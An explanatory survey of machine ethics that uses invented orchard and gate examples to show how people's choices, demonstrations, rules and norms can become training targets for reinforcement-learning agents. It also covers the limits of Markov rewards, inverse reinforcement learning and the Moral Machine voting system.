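# Asking people what the best behaviour is, and using their answers as moral norms for AI agents

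## What people can be asked, and how the answer reaches the agent

Machine ethics is the study of how to make robots, software agents and other autonomous systems behave ethically. One way to give such a system a moral target is to ask people how it should act and train it on their answers. People can answer by choosing between outcomes, acting out the behaviour they want, describing it or programming it. The training is often reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, searched seven databases for work that combines the two fields and found that the number of publications had risen steadily since 2020, with a peak in 2023.

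### An agent in an orchard

An invented example illustrates the vocabulary. An agent shares an orchard with a neighbour. Every morning there are six ripe apples on the agent's trees and six on the neighbour's, and any left at dusk rot. The agent's apples sell for one coin each, while the neighbour's are a better variety and sell for two. The agent starts first and has time to pick six apples. The neighbour comes later, has time to pick four, and picks only from his own trees.

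A state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, here the apples left on each side and the time left to pick them. An action is what the agent can do in a state: pick from its own trees, pick from the neighbour's, or wait. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in every state it can meet, and a reward function gives a number to each step, say the coins the agent earns by it. The return is the sum of those numbers over time. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, use the standard definition of its expected value for a policy π:

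$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

Here R is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, and the expectation averages over chance events, such as wind that brings down fruit. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a coin earned one step later counts as 0.9 of a coin, and one earned two steps later counts as 0.81.

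A policy is optimal for a given reward function if it has the highest expected return from every state. If the reward is the agent's own coins, added up over one day without discounting, the optimal policy is to take all six of the neighbour's apples. That brings 12 coins, compared with 6 from the agent's own trees. Better training would not change this, because the reward function does not account for the neighbour.

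### Four ways of asking

The target policy is the behaviour that people choose, demonstrate, describe or program as the best, and that the agent is then trained to follow. If people would accept several policies, the aim is the acceptable-policy set, which contains all of them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a useful way to see how much an answer reveals. It treats every answer as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody listed the options, and links each option to some behaviour of the agent. Its example is a small grid world with a rug, where the unknown reward depends on staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching a goal.

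The easiest thing to ask of a person is to choose between two outcomes. She sees two days in the orchard, one in which the agent picks its own six apples and one in which it strips the neighbour's trees, and she picks the better day. In the rug world, a comparison rules out the half of the candidate rewards under which walking on the rug is good, but it gives no information about the goal, since both paths end there. From the orchard comparison, the learner likewise cannot tell whether the better day is good enough, or whether she objected to the taking, to the neighbour's empty basket or to the agent's own fruit left to rot.

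A demonstration is a record of a person acting as the agent should act. Jeon and colleagues read it as a choice from all the paths the person could have taken, so it rules out more possible rewards. In the rug world, it also rules out rewards under which the goal is bad or a dirty rug is good. This extra information depends on an assumption about which options the person had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead to a worse reward. Someone who never touches the neighbour's trees may think it is forbidden, or may not have noticed that the gate was open. The record also covers only what happened, so if no storm dropped the neighbour's fruit on the agent's side, it doesn't show what to do with that fruit.

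The instruction "Respect your neighbour's trees" is meant to cover the storm too, but the agent still has to work out which behaviour fits the words. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water", which a robot can satisfy by never moving. A listener who considers what else the speaker could have said will reject that reading, because a speaker who wanted the robot to stand still would have asked for that. "Respect" needs more of this interpretation than "water" does. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that takes two apples the neighbour could never have picked respects his trees.

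When a person programs an agent, nobody interprets what she wrote. She writes "if the tree is the neighbour's, do not pick", and a delegate, a program that decides on her behalf by rules she set beforehand, carries it out. The rule leaves out the cases she did not foresee and her reasons, which might have helped to settle those cases. Abel and colleagues criticise systems of ethical rules in general because the agent cannot reason about conditions that nobody encoded. A reward function is also a kind of program, and Jeon and colleagues advise against taking even an expert's at face value, because it can be trusted only for the environments its designer had in mind, where many other reward functions would have produced similar behaviour.

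The boundary between describing and programming is partly a matter of convention. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and sorted deliberate feedback by whether the person evaluates, instructs or describes, with rules and constraints counted as describing. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses "description" more narrowly, for feedback in which the person picks out features of a state and an action and attaches a number to them. Metz and colleagues also distinguish feedback on behaviour the person has observed from feedback on hypothetical cases, which matters for moral questions. Comparisons usually concern what the agent has already done, while rules and demonstrations can cover situations it has never been in, where people would most want guidance.

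### Optimal by which standard

A person asked for the "optimal" behaviour in the orchard may answer any of four questions, and each answer describes a different policy. She may say what is best for herself as the agent's owner, or what is best for the two households together. She may say what one ought to do, for example that nobody should take another's fruit without permission. Or she may say what others would approve of, which could include taking a single apple from a neighbour's tree if village custom allows it.

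| What "optimal" means | Apples the agent picks | Agent's coins | Neighbour's coins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for me | 6 of the neighbour's | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Best for the group | 2 of the neighbour's, 4 of its own | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| What one ought to do | 6 of its own | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| What others would approve of | 1 of the neighbour's, 5 of its own | 7 | 8 | 15 |

The group does best when the agent takes exactly the two apples that the neighbour has no time to pick. A strictly utilitarian respondent would say that this is also what one ought to do, so the rows can have the same answer for some people but not for others.

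Whether an experimenter can tell the readings apart depends on the question. If she is asked again to compare the two days from before, with six of the agent's own apples against six of the neighbour's, only "best for me" favours the raid. The other three readings all favour the agent's own trees, so more comparisons of this kind would not separate them. Comparing two surplus apples with none would separate the good of the group from the duty not to take. Comparing one apple with none would separate that duty from the custom of the village. Jeon and colleagues' formalism combines all these readings into a single quantity, the intended reward, which is whatever the person is assumed to be maximising.

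Individual and group interests conflict most sharply in a social dilemma, where each member gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) gives payoffs for the best-known example, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. A player therefore gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does. The orchard example is more one-sided because the neighbour never raids back.

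### When a judgement is a norm

One person's answer, even about what one ought to do, is a judgement. A norm is a rule about what is permitted, required or forbidden that members of a group share and expect one another to follow. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm more exactly, as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, a type of action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it (prevalence) and demand this of each other (normative demand). Queueing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because many people do it and nobody demands it.

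The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes a tradition in philosophy that treats norms as equilibria supported by self-fulfilling expectations, in which people comply because they expect others to comply. "What others would approve of" therefore deserves its own question. The answer is a belief about the group, and Malle and colleagues point out that people's beliefs about how common a norm is are not always accurate.

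A sanction is a penalty or a sign of disapproval that one agent imposes on another for breaking a norm. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of their definition of a norm because a community might uphold a norm without ever having needed a sanction. An enforcement norm is a norm about who should punish whom, for what, and how severely. People who agree on the norm "Take no more than one apple" may well disagree about the enforcement norm "Only the owner may demand the fruit back, and no more than twice over."

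A machine with norm competence, as Malle and colleagues use the idea, must recognise which context it is in, because norms vary by context. When they asked people for the norms that apply in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the answers were specific to the scene. The machine must also distinguish prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions, and grade them by strength, since "forbidden" is stronger than "frowned upon". When every available act breaks some norm, it should break the weaker one. In their preliminary data, prevalence ranged from 94% down to 21% among the eight most common norms for a scene, and the definition of a norm doesn't specify how many people must agree.

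An agent could learn norms from explicit instruction, from patterns of behaviour, from the consequences of behaviour, and from approval or disapproval. Malle and colleagues point out limits to what it can learn by watching people. Someone who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing visible. Common behaviour doesn't always reflect a norm either, since many people at the beach eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. Disapproval is informative but rare in law-abiding places, which are where one would want to train an agent. They recommend starting the agent with a set of norms and letting it learn more, including by asking for advice. This is a decent argument for asking people directly, though instructions always leave part of the context unstated.

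### From the answer to the training

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy them. The learner adjusts its policy to match recorded pairs of state and action until it does what the person did in each state. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), a configurable interface for collecting several kinds of feedback, treats a demonstration as a reference for optimal behaviour, which a developer can use for direct copying or give the highest possible reward. Copying requires no theory of why the person acted as she did, so it provides no grounds for what the agent does in a state that no demonstrator visited.

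Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain people's observed behaviour, and the agent then trains on that function in the ordinary way. Jeon and colleagues assume that the probability of a person choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward, with one parameter for how reliably she chooses well. Each answer then shifts the estimate towards reward functions that make that answer likely, so comparisons, demonstrations and sentences can all contribute to the same estimate. In their experiments, demonstrations were the most informative early on, and comparisons were the most informative later, for fine adjustment. They calculated informativeness from their formula for human choice, so the finding depends on how accurate that formula is. The inferred reward can also be wrong in ways that only show up later. If someone spends the day at her own apple trees,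 both "own apples are worth more" and "the neighbour's apples are off limits" explain her behaviour, but the two rewards lead to different behaviour once her trees are bare. Some policies that people would accept cannot come from any reward function of this kind, however much data there is.

A developer can also keep the agent's reward and constrain its actions. Tennant and colleagues describe a "normative supervisor", a logic program that checks the agent's possible actions against a set of norms and passes on only the compliant ones, or a relaxed set if none complies fully. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) builds the same supervisor into learning. It adds a second reward function that registers violations, calls a policy ethical if it is optimal by that function, and then looks for the ethical policy that does best at the ordinary task. In the orchard,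 if the only norm forbids taking the neighbour's fruit, an agent that stands idle all day is ethical in this sense. Under the best ethical policy, the agent picks its own six apples. A constraint suits answers that are prohibitions, but it doesn't satisfy a respondent who wanted the agent to help the neighbour with his surplus.

People's answers can also determine what other agents punish. The agent keeps its selfish reward, and people's judgement affects it through the penalties it receives. The agent earns one coin more from each apple it takes from its neighbour than from one of its own, so a fine of more than one coin per apple removes the temptation if someone notices every theft. If someone notices only half of them, the fine has to exceed two coins. Unlike the other three routes, this one therefore requires people to say which acts deserve a sanction, how large it should be and who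 may impose it.

### Asking people, or writing the morality in

A designer could instead have written the reward without asking anyone. If the reward is the agent's coins plus the neighbour's, the agent learns the policy that yields 16 coins, but the designer has decided for everyone that the best behaviour is whatever is best for the group. Tennant and colleagues place methods on a continuum from rules that designers write in to values that agents learn from people, with hand-written moral rewards in between. Written principles are easier to inspect, but they can contradict one another and miss what people find hard to put into words. Learned values can capture some of that, but learning them means giving up guarantees. Tennant and colleagues explicitly leave open whose values an agent should have.

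Vishwanath and colleagues found that most papers in their review did not identify whose ethics the system followed. Their table lists a source for only 14 papers. The source is a designer or researcher in four of them, and a user, a cooperating human, an expert demonstrator or a human-machine team in the rest. (The review gives its total as 62 papers in one place and 48 in another.) When people are asked for their judgements, designers still decide which two outcomes to show them, and someone has to combine many differing answers into one target. Jeon and colleagues call the ethics of this last step, known as aggregation, an open problem.

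Abel and colleagues built an agent that asks the questions itself, in two toy problems where the designers wrote the possible answers and a simulated companion gave one of them. In "Cake or Death", the agent considers it equally likely that baking a cake for someone is ethical (worth 1) or that killing three people is (worth 3). Baking without asking has an expected value of 0.5, and killing without asking has an expected value of 1.5. Asking first carries no penalty and has an expected value of 2.

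In their other problem, a robot must fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, and it does not know whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. Asking carries a penalty of 0.5. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask if there is a fire, but the values they print support this only for some of the robot's beliefs about its owner. If the robot thinks the two preferences are equally likely, the long, safe route is worth 5.7 and asking is worth at most 5.6. Asking is the better choice only if the robot already puts the probability that its owner cares more about the object above about 62%. Otherwise, it would do better to take the long route without asking.

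## When a policy people accept can be written as a reward

Reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to collecting as much as possible of some numerical reward. If that were true of every goal, a developer could train any behaviour people accept by finding the right numbers. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with "Cake or Death", proves that there are exceptions. It imagines a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants, and a learning agent, Bob, who pursues whatever reward she gives him. Her rewards are Markov, as is standard in the field, meaning that they depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything that happened earlier.

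### Three ways to state a task

Alice can list the policies she would be content with, called an acceptable-policy set. In the orchard, the set might contain every policy that leaves the neighbour's trees alone. A reward function expresses the set if all the policies in it have the same expected return from the starting state and all other policies have a lower one. Abel and colleagues also examine a looser condition, which lets accepted policies differ in return as long as each has a higher return than every rejected policy.

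An ordering of policies carries more information than a set of acceptable ones. Alice can add that stripping the neighbour's trees is worse than standing idle all day, although she accepts neither. An ordering of trajectories ranks sequences of states and actions. Alice can use such an ordering to ask for six apples by noon or, failing that, three by ten o'clock. Abel and colleagues prove that each of these three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

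### The same side at both gates

One such case is small enough to work out by hand. The agent carries its apples along a lane, alternating between a north gate and a south gate. At each gate it meets the neighbour and passes him on the left or on the right, and either way it goes on to the other gate. The villagers accept either side as long as it is the same at both gates, so they accept LL (left at both) and RR (right at both) and reject LR and RL.

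The side the agent takes has no effect on where it goes next, so every policy visits the gates equally often. Let N and S be the number of visits to the north and south gates, with later visits discounted. The value of each policy is then a sum of two separate parts:

$$V(LL) = N\,R(\text{north}, L) + S\,R(\text{south}, L)$$

$$V(RR) = N\,R(\text{north}, R) + S\,R(\text{south}, R)$$

The mixtures use the same four terms in a different pairing, which gives

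$$V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)$$

For both accepted policies to beat both mixtures, the left side would have to be larger than the right, which is impossible for any choice of rewards.

Suppose a designer tries to find such a reward when γ is 0.9 and the agent starts at the north gate, so that N is about 5.26 and S about 4.74. A reward of 1 for passing on the left at the north gate gives LL a value of 5.26. To bring RR up to the same value, the designer can add a reward of 1.11 for passing on the right at the south gate. But LR then earns both rewards and has the highest value, 10.53.

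Abel and colleagues prove the result for an agent that must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states, which is the same puzzle with the labels at one gate swapped. They add that changing the discount factor or the way the agent moves between the states would not help. From any policy, one can reach an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time without ever doing worse. The route from LL to RR passes through a mixture, LR or RL, which would have to be at least as good as LL. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for the same reason.

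Plain prohibitions can be written as a reward. If people say which actions they allow in each state, a penalty of 1 for each forbidden action makes all the permitted policies equally good and every policy that commits a violation worse. Problems arise when what is acceptable in one state depends on what the agent does in another. Some demands for fairness have this form, such as the demand that a seller charge two customers the same price, whatever that price is.

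A designer who needs only one acceptable policy can also avoid the problem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, point out that every policy that involves no chance and depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. At the gates, a reward of 1 for every pass on the left makes LL optimal. It also ranks RR last, below both mixtures, although the villagers like RR as much as LL. This ranking matters because, as Skalse and Abate argue, training often can't reach the optimum in complex environments, so a reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training produces.

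Abel and colleagues describe another kind of exception, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so both earn the same under any reward. If nobody in a village ever loses a purse, Alice cannot write a reward that favours an agent that would return a lost purse over one that would keep it.

Some tasks meet only the looser condition. Suppose the agent has to close at least one of two gates. A reward of 1 for each gate closed ranks all three acceptable policies above leaving both open, but any reward that makes those three exactly equal makes leaving both open equal to them too. An agent trained on the reward of 1 per gate will learn to close both, even though Alice never preferred that to closing just one.

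### Deciding whether a reward exists

For a finite environment that Alice knows completely, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either builds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. It first lists the fringe, which is every rejected policy that differs from an accepted one in exactly one state. For each accepted or fringe policy, it calculates how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the matching reward, so the requirements on the values are linear conditions on the unknown rewards. The accepted policies must all have the same value, and each fringe policy's value must be lower by at least a margin ε. A linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear conditions, finds the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above zero, those rewards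 express the task. Checking only the fringe is enough, because any path of improvements from a rejected policy to the optimum must pass through it.

At the two gates, the fringe consists of LR and RL. The value of each must be lower than V(LL) by at least ε, so V(LR) + V(RL) + 2ε ≤ 2V(LL). The accepted policies have equal values, so 2V(LL) = V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL). It follows that 2ε ≤ 0, so the algorithm reports that there is no reward.

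The algorithm is efficient in that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of its input, but the input includes Alice's whole list of accepted policies. Ten states with three actions each allow 59,049 policies, which is too many for anyone to sort through one by one.

She must also know which environment the agent will be in. Abel and colleagues construct two environments in which an action that keeps the agent in place in one moves it away in the other. Each environment has a reward that captures the same set of acceptable policies, but no single reward works in both. Their proof covers only rewards that depend on the state. A reward for the actions themselves would work in both environments in this example, but they suspect that similar cases exist for richer rewards.

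To see how common the exceptions are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of several small environments, typically with four states, three actions and two accepted policies. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be written as a reward, and the share that could not grew as the accepted policies became less alike. Because the sets were random rather than based on people's judgments, these figures are weak evidence of how often a real moral target would fail. A target made up mostly of prohibitions should fail less often.

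A further test used a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways on 35% of its moves. The researchers chose two acceptable policies themselves. Both are extremely cautious, so next to the fire the agent takes only safe moves and relies on slips to make progress. An agent trained on the algorithm's reward quickly learned one of the two policies. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour.

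### Giving the agent a memory

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that the impossibility holds for rewards that are Markov in the states Alice started with. If the state also records which side the agent took at the previous gate, a reward of 1 for taking that side again gives LL and RR a return of 9 each at γ = 0.9, while the mixtures get 0. A reward machine is a small automaton that keeps track of what has happened and gives rewards accordingly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly proves that, in a two-state environment, a reward machine can produce an ordering of four policies that a Markov reward cannot.

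The designer has to know what is worth remembering, though. Remembering one side is enough for the gates, but a promise the agent made last month needs a longer record. Abel and colleagues warn that rewards based on the whole history may not be reasonable to learn, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

Another repair is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) includes a proof that, for any set of deterministic policies (policies that never choose at random), some combination of rewards can pick out that set, but it gives no algorithm for checking its conditions. At the gates, the designer could require the agent's share of left passes to be the same at both gates. LL and RR meet this requirement, and the mixtures don't. But an agent that tosses a coin at every gate also meets it on average, and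 the villagers would probably like that agent least.

### From behaviour back to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning works in the other direction, inferring a reward from behaviour, but a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) call this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the most extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

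Systems that infer rewards from demonstrations, such as those for Pac-Man and for a rescue task, therefore need a way to choose among the candidate rewards. Ng and Russell pick a reward under which the observed policy scores as far above the alternatives as possible. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) keep a probability distribution over rewards rather than choosing one. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) shows that the choice sometimes matters little. If the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, the agent performs nearly as well as the expert under that reward, even though it may never recover it. This result applies only to the setting in which the expert gave the demonstration.

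These methods assume that the person acts well by her own standards, or nearly so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

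A woman walks past her neighbour's trees in the orchard every day without touching them. She may respect his property and act on that competently, or she may want his apples and fail to take them every time. If a reward and a planner fit her behaviour, so do the opposite reward and the opposite planner. She may also want nothing and walk past out of habit, which is the zero reward again. More observation would not settle it, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already assumes the observer knows exactly what she does in every state.

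Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. A short program can build the absurd pairs directly from the behaviour, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. The opposite pair is about as simple as the true one. A realistic pair has to include the size of each bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids more for chocolate than for wine. They argue, but don't prove, that realistic explanations are more complex, and their formal results depend on a "reasonable" choice of programming language.

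Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation cannot supply these beliefs. People read one another's motives fairly well, so they must share some of them. Asking the woman directly still requires such an assumption, because her answer is also behaviour, and a listener has to assume that it reflects what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions changes how people assess their own values.

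### Treating mistakes as noise

The usual remedy is the exponential rule that Jeon and colleagues use, which treats mistakes as random:

$$P(\text{behaviour}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{return})$$

The parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. If the returns of two options differ by 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5.

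This formula is enough to rule out the absurd explanations. Suppose she makes the same choice between two options ten times in a row. A zero reward gives that record a probability of about 0.1%. With β = 1, a reward that favours her choice by 1 gives it about 4.4%, and the opposite reward makes it far less likely than either. The formula can rule these explanations out because it assumes that people tend to choose what they value, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

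The noise model also assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones and that mistakes don't repeat in a pattern. According to the cited research, it explains human behaviour better on various data sets, but it leads to wrong inferences when errors are systematic. If the woman forgets the last row of her own trees every day, someone using the model would conclude that she doesn't want those apples.

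The formula also cannot produce a reward that doesn't exist. Suppose half the villagers demonstrate LL at the gates and the other half RR. Across the records, left and right are equally common at each gate, so the best-fitting Markov reward makes them equally good. All four policies then tie, and the trained agent may well adopt a mixture that every villager rejects. Skalse and Abate point out more generally that most reward-learning algorithms fit a single Markov reward, which is the wrong model in many situations.

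### What must remain possible

Skalse and Abate call a task modal when the instruction is about what must remain possible. One of their examples is "You should always be *able* to return to the start state", which requires the agent to keep a way back open, whether or not it ever goes back. Many moral demands look like this. For example, people may require that the agent never leave the neighbour unable to reach his own trees, even on days when he doesn't intend to go there.

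A Markov reward can express such a task in any one environment whose workings the designer knows. She can list every state in which a cart or a locked gate blocks the neighbour's way and attach a penalty to each, but her list would be wrong for another orchard. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses the task across all environments, unless the task does not really depend on what is possible. They consider this a serious limit, because the point of reinforcement learning is to set tasks for environments that nobody has mapped.

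They prove related limits for tasks with several objectives. If someone ranks policies by how they score on several rewards, a single reward can reproduce the ranking only if it amounts to a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, a single reward therefore cannot rank policies by how the worse-off household fares, or put avoiding violations strictly before coins. A cautious person may also prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, designers cannot in general build in that caution by reshaping the reward.

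Skalse and Abate use a demanding standard, since the reward has to reproduce the whole ranking of policies, not only identify the best ones. An agent can also learn some of these tasks without encoding them in a single reward function, because specialised algorithms exist for strict priorities, for risk and for certain modal tasks.

### Reasons that a single number leaves out

A reward can produce the right behaviour and still leave out much of what moral philosophers mean by acting rightly. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with the categories philosophers use for normative judgements. "Right", "wrong" and "required" give a verdict on an action, while "good" and "better" allow degrees. "Fitting" describes an appropriate response to a situation, and a reason counts for or against an action without settling the matter.

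A reward comes in degrees, so Knoks and Slavkovik think it could represent goodness or a reason, but not rightness. An action can count as right only if it belongs to the optimal policy. The reward can also represent only one kind of reason, because everything is combined into one number. They use the example of a man who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and comes across a drowning child. He ought to save the child, but he owes his friend an apology because the promise still matters. Once everything is added up, the total doesn't show the promise separately, so it can't explain why he owes the apology.

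They apply this to existing systems. One strength of "Cake or Death" is that its separate "true ethical utility function" gives the word "moral" something to refer to. But that function also implies that killing three people is right in one of its states. They criticise a Pac-Man system for mixing game points with moral penalties instead of keeping the two standards separate. A third system gives each value its own reward and ranks the values in a fixed order. This allows for several kinds of reason, but it can't account for changes in their relative importance. Saving a drowning child outweighs keeping a promise, for example, but the same promise might outweigh a smaller benefit to that child.

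The argument is conceptual, and it seems stronger against treating a reward as an account of morality than against using one to train an agent. If people judge that the agent ought to keep off the neighbour's trees, their reasons support that policy whatever numbers the developer uses to teach it. But the agent still could not give those reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik object that "it maximized the reward" is no real justification, and their objection applies equally when the reward came from asking people.

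### Copying the policy instead

To avoid the trouble with rewards, a developer could train the agent directly to do what people said or showed. Copying a villager who keeps left produces LL, even though no reward expresses the full set of policies the villagers accept. The developer also doesn't have to separate the villager's values from her mistakes, but the agent will then copy the mistakes.

Copying a whole village is harder. If half the demonstrators keep left and half keep right, an agent without memory learns to pass on each side half the time. It then switches sides between gates about half the time, which no demonstrator did. To avoid this, someone has to pick one accepted policy before the copying starts, or the agent has to remember which side it took.

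Armstrong and Mindermann say researchers often prefer to learn a reward rather than a policy because the agent may have to outperform people, work in new environments or be open to inspection. A reward is also usually much more compact. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes writing out the policy as the most direct approach, but a reward as often easier to specify. Even putting a peg in a hole using camera images takes a complicated reward, though. When the goal is moral behaviour, outperforming people matters less than it does in a game, because people's judgement is the standard, but working in new environments matters a great deal.

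If people specify a complete target policy, it makes little difference whether the agent copies the policy or is rewarded for following it. A reward of 1 for every action that matches the policy, and 0 for every other action, makes the policy optimal in any environment with the same states and actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of reward degenerate, because it restates the behaviour without explaining it. Writing such a reward also requires people to say what the agent should do in every state it can meet.

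## Choosing who is spared and who is treated: self-driving cars and kidney patients

Hardly anyone could say what an agent should do in every situation it could face, so several projects ask people to choose between two outcomes, which almost anyone can do. Researchers then fit a statistical model to these choices and use the model to decide cases that nobody has judged. The projects' subjects include self-driving cars that cannot avoid killing someone and patients who need a kidney. The crashes, patients and transplants were all invented.

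### The Moral Machine

Researchers opened the Moral Machine website in June 2016. Visitors saw a picture of a self-driving car with two possible outcomes and the question "What should the self-driving car do?" In one dilemma, the car's brakes have failed. If it keeps going straight, it kills three elderly pedestrians (two men and a woman) who are crossing against the light. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, and each session had 13 dilemmas.

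*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session contained one fully random dilemma and two on each of six contrasts: men and women, young and old, fit and large people, high and low social status, humans and pets, and more lives and fewer. The program also randomly varied whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car did nothing. This let the researchers estimate each factor's effect averaged over all the others.

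The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for the young than for the elderly. One of the two groups always survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1, which means visitors spared the younger group about three times out of four. This was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Visitors also showed weaker but clear preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people.

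Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters. A Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, an Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern one includes Latin America and some countries with French influence. The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a strong preference for women and for fit people. All three clusters had a moderate preference for people who cross legally and a weak one for pedestrians over passengers.

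Some of these differences were correlated with social conditions. People in countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in countries with greater income inequality more strongly preferred to spare high-status characters. Countries that differed more from the United States culturally also tended to differ more from it in their answers (a correlation of 0.49).

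The sample consists of people who chose to visit the site, mostly men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Awad and colleagues checked how much this mattered by reweighting the American answers to match census data. All the effects kept their direction and order except the second smallest. Age, education, gender, income, politics and religion also did not reverse any preference among the 492,921 visitors who answered questions about themselves. The directions therefore look fairly secure. But reweighting can't correct for other differences between people who seek out such a website and people who don't, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word.

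### A vote among models of the voters

The averages describe what people prefer, but they don't determine what a car should do. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used about 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors to build a system that chooses what the car does. They intended it only for emergencies in which every technical solution has failed and the law doesn't settle what to do.

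The system starts with a separate model of each voter. It represents an outcome x as a list of 23 numbers, such as how many women are affected and whether they are crossing legally. The voter has a weight for each number, and the weights β turn an outcome into a score, β·x. Random noise accounts for answers that don't fit the scores. The probability that she prefers x to another outcome z is then

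$$P(x \text{ over } z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot x - \beta \cdot z\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the first pulls ahead. The learning step finds the weights that make her actual answers most probable.

An invented example has three voters and two features: the number of people spared and how many of them are crossing legally. A self-driving car must spare either two people crossing against the light or one person crossing legally, a dilemma none of the voters has seen.

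| | Weight per person | Extra weight if crossing legally | Score for sparing the two | Score for sparing the one | Probability of choosing the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 79% |
| Ben | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 73% |
| Cleo | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2% |
| Summary model | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 42% |

The next step averages the voters' weights to make one summary model. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this brings the summary model's utilities as close as possible to the average of the voters' utilities. The car then compares the two summary scores, 1.6 and 1.8, and spares the person crossing legally, who has the higher score. If three people were crossing against the light, their score would be 2.4 and the car would spare them instead.

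A majority vote would have spared the two, since Ana and Ben both favour that. Averaging the three probabilities would also favour the two, at 51%. Cleo prevails because averaging the weights takes their size into account, and hers differ by more. The model holds the noise fixed, so large weights also represent consistent answers. A voter who follows one rule without exception therefore has more influence than one whose answers vary.

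Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that common voting rules, including plurality and Borda count (which gives points for each place in a ranking), would all accept the option with the highest summary score. This removes the need to argue about which rule to use, but only once the summary model has replaced the voters. The voters themselves might have chosen a different option.

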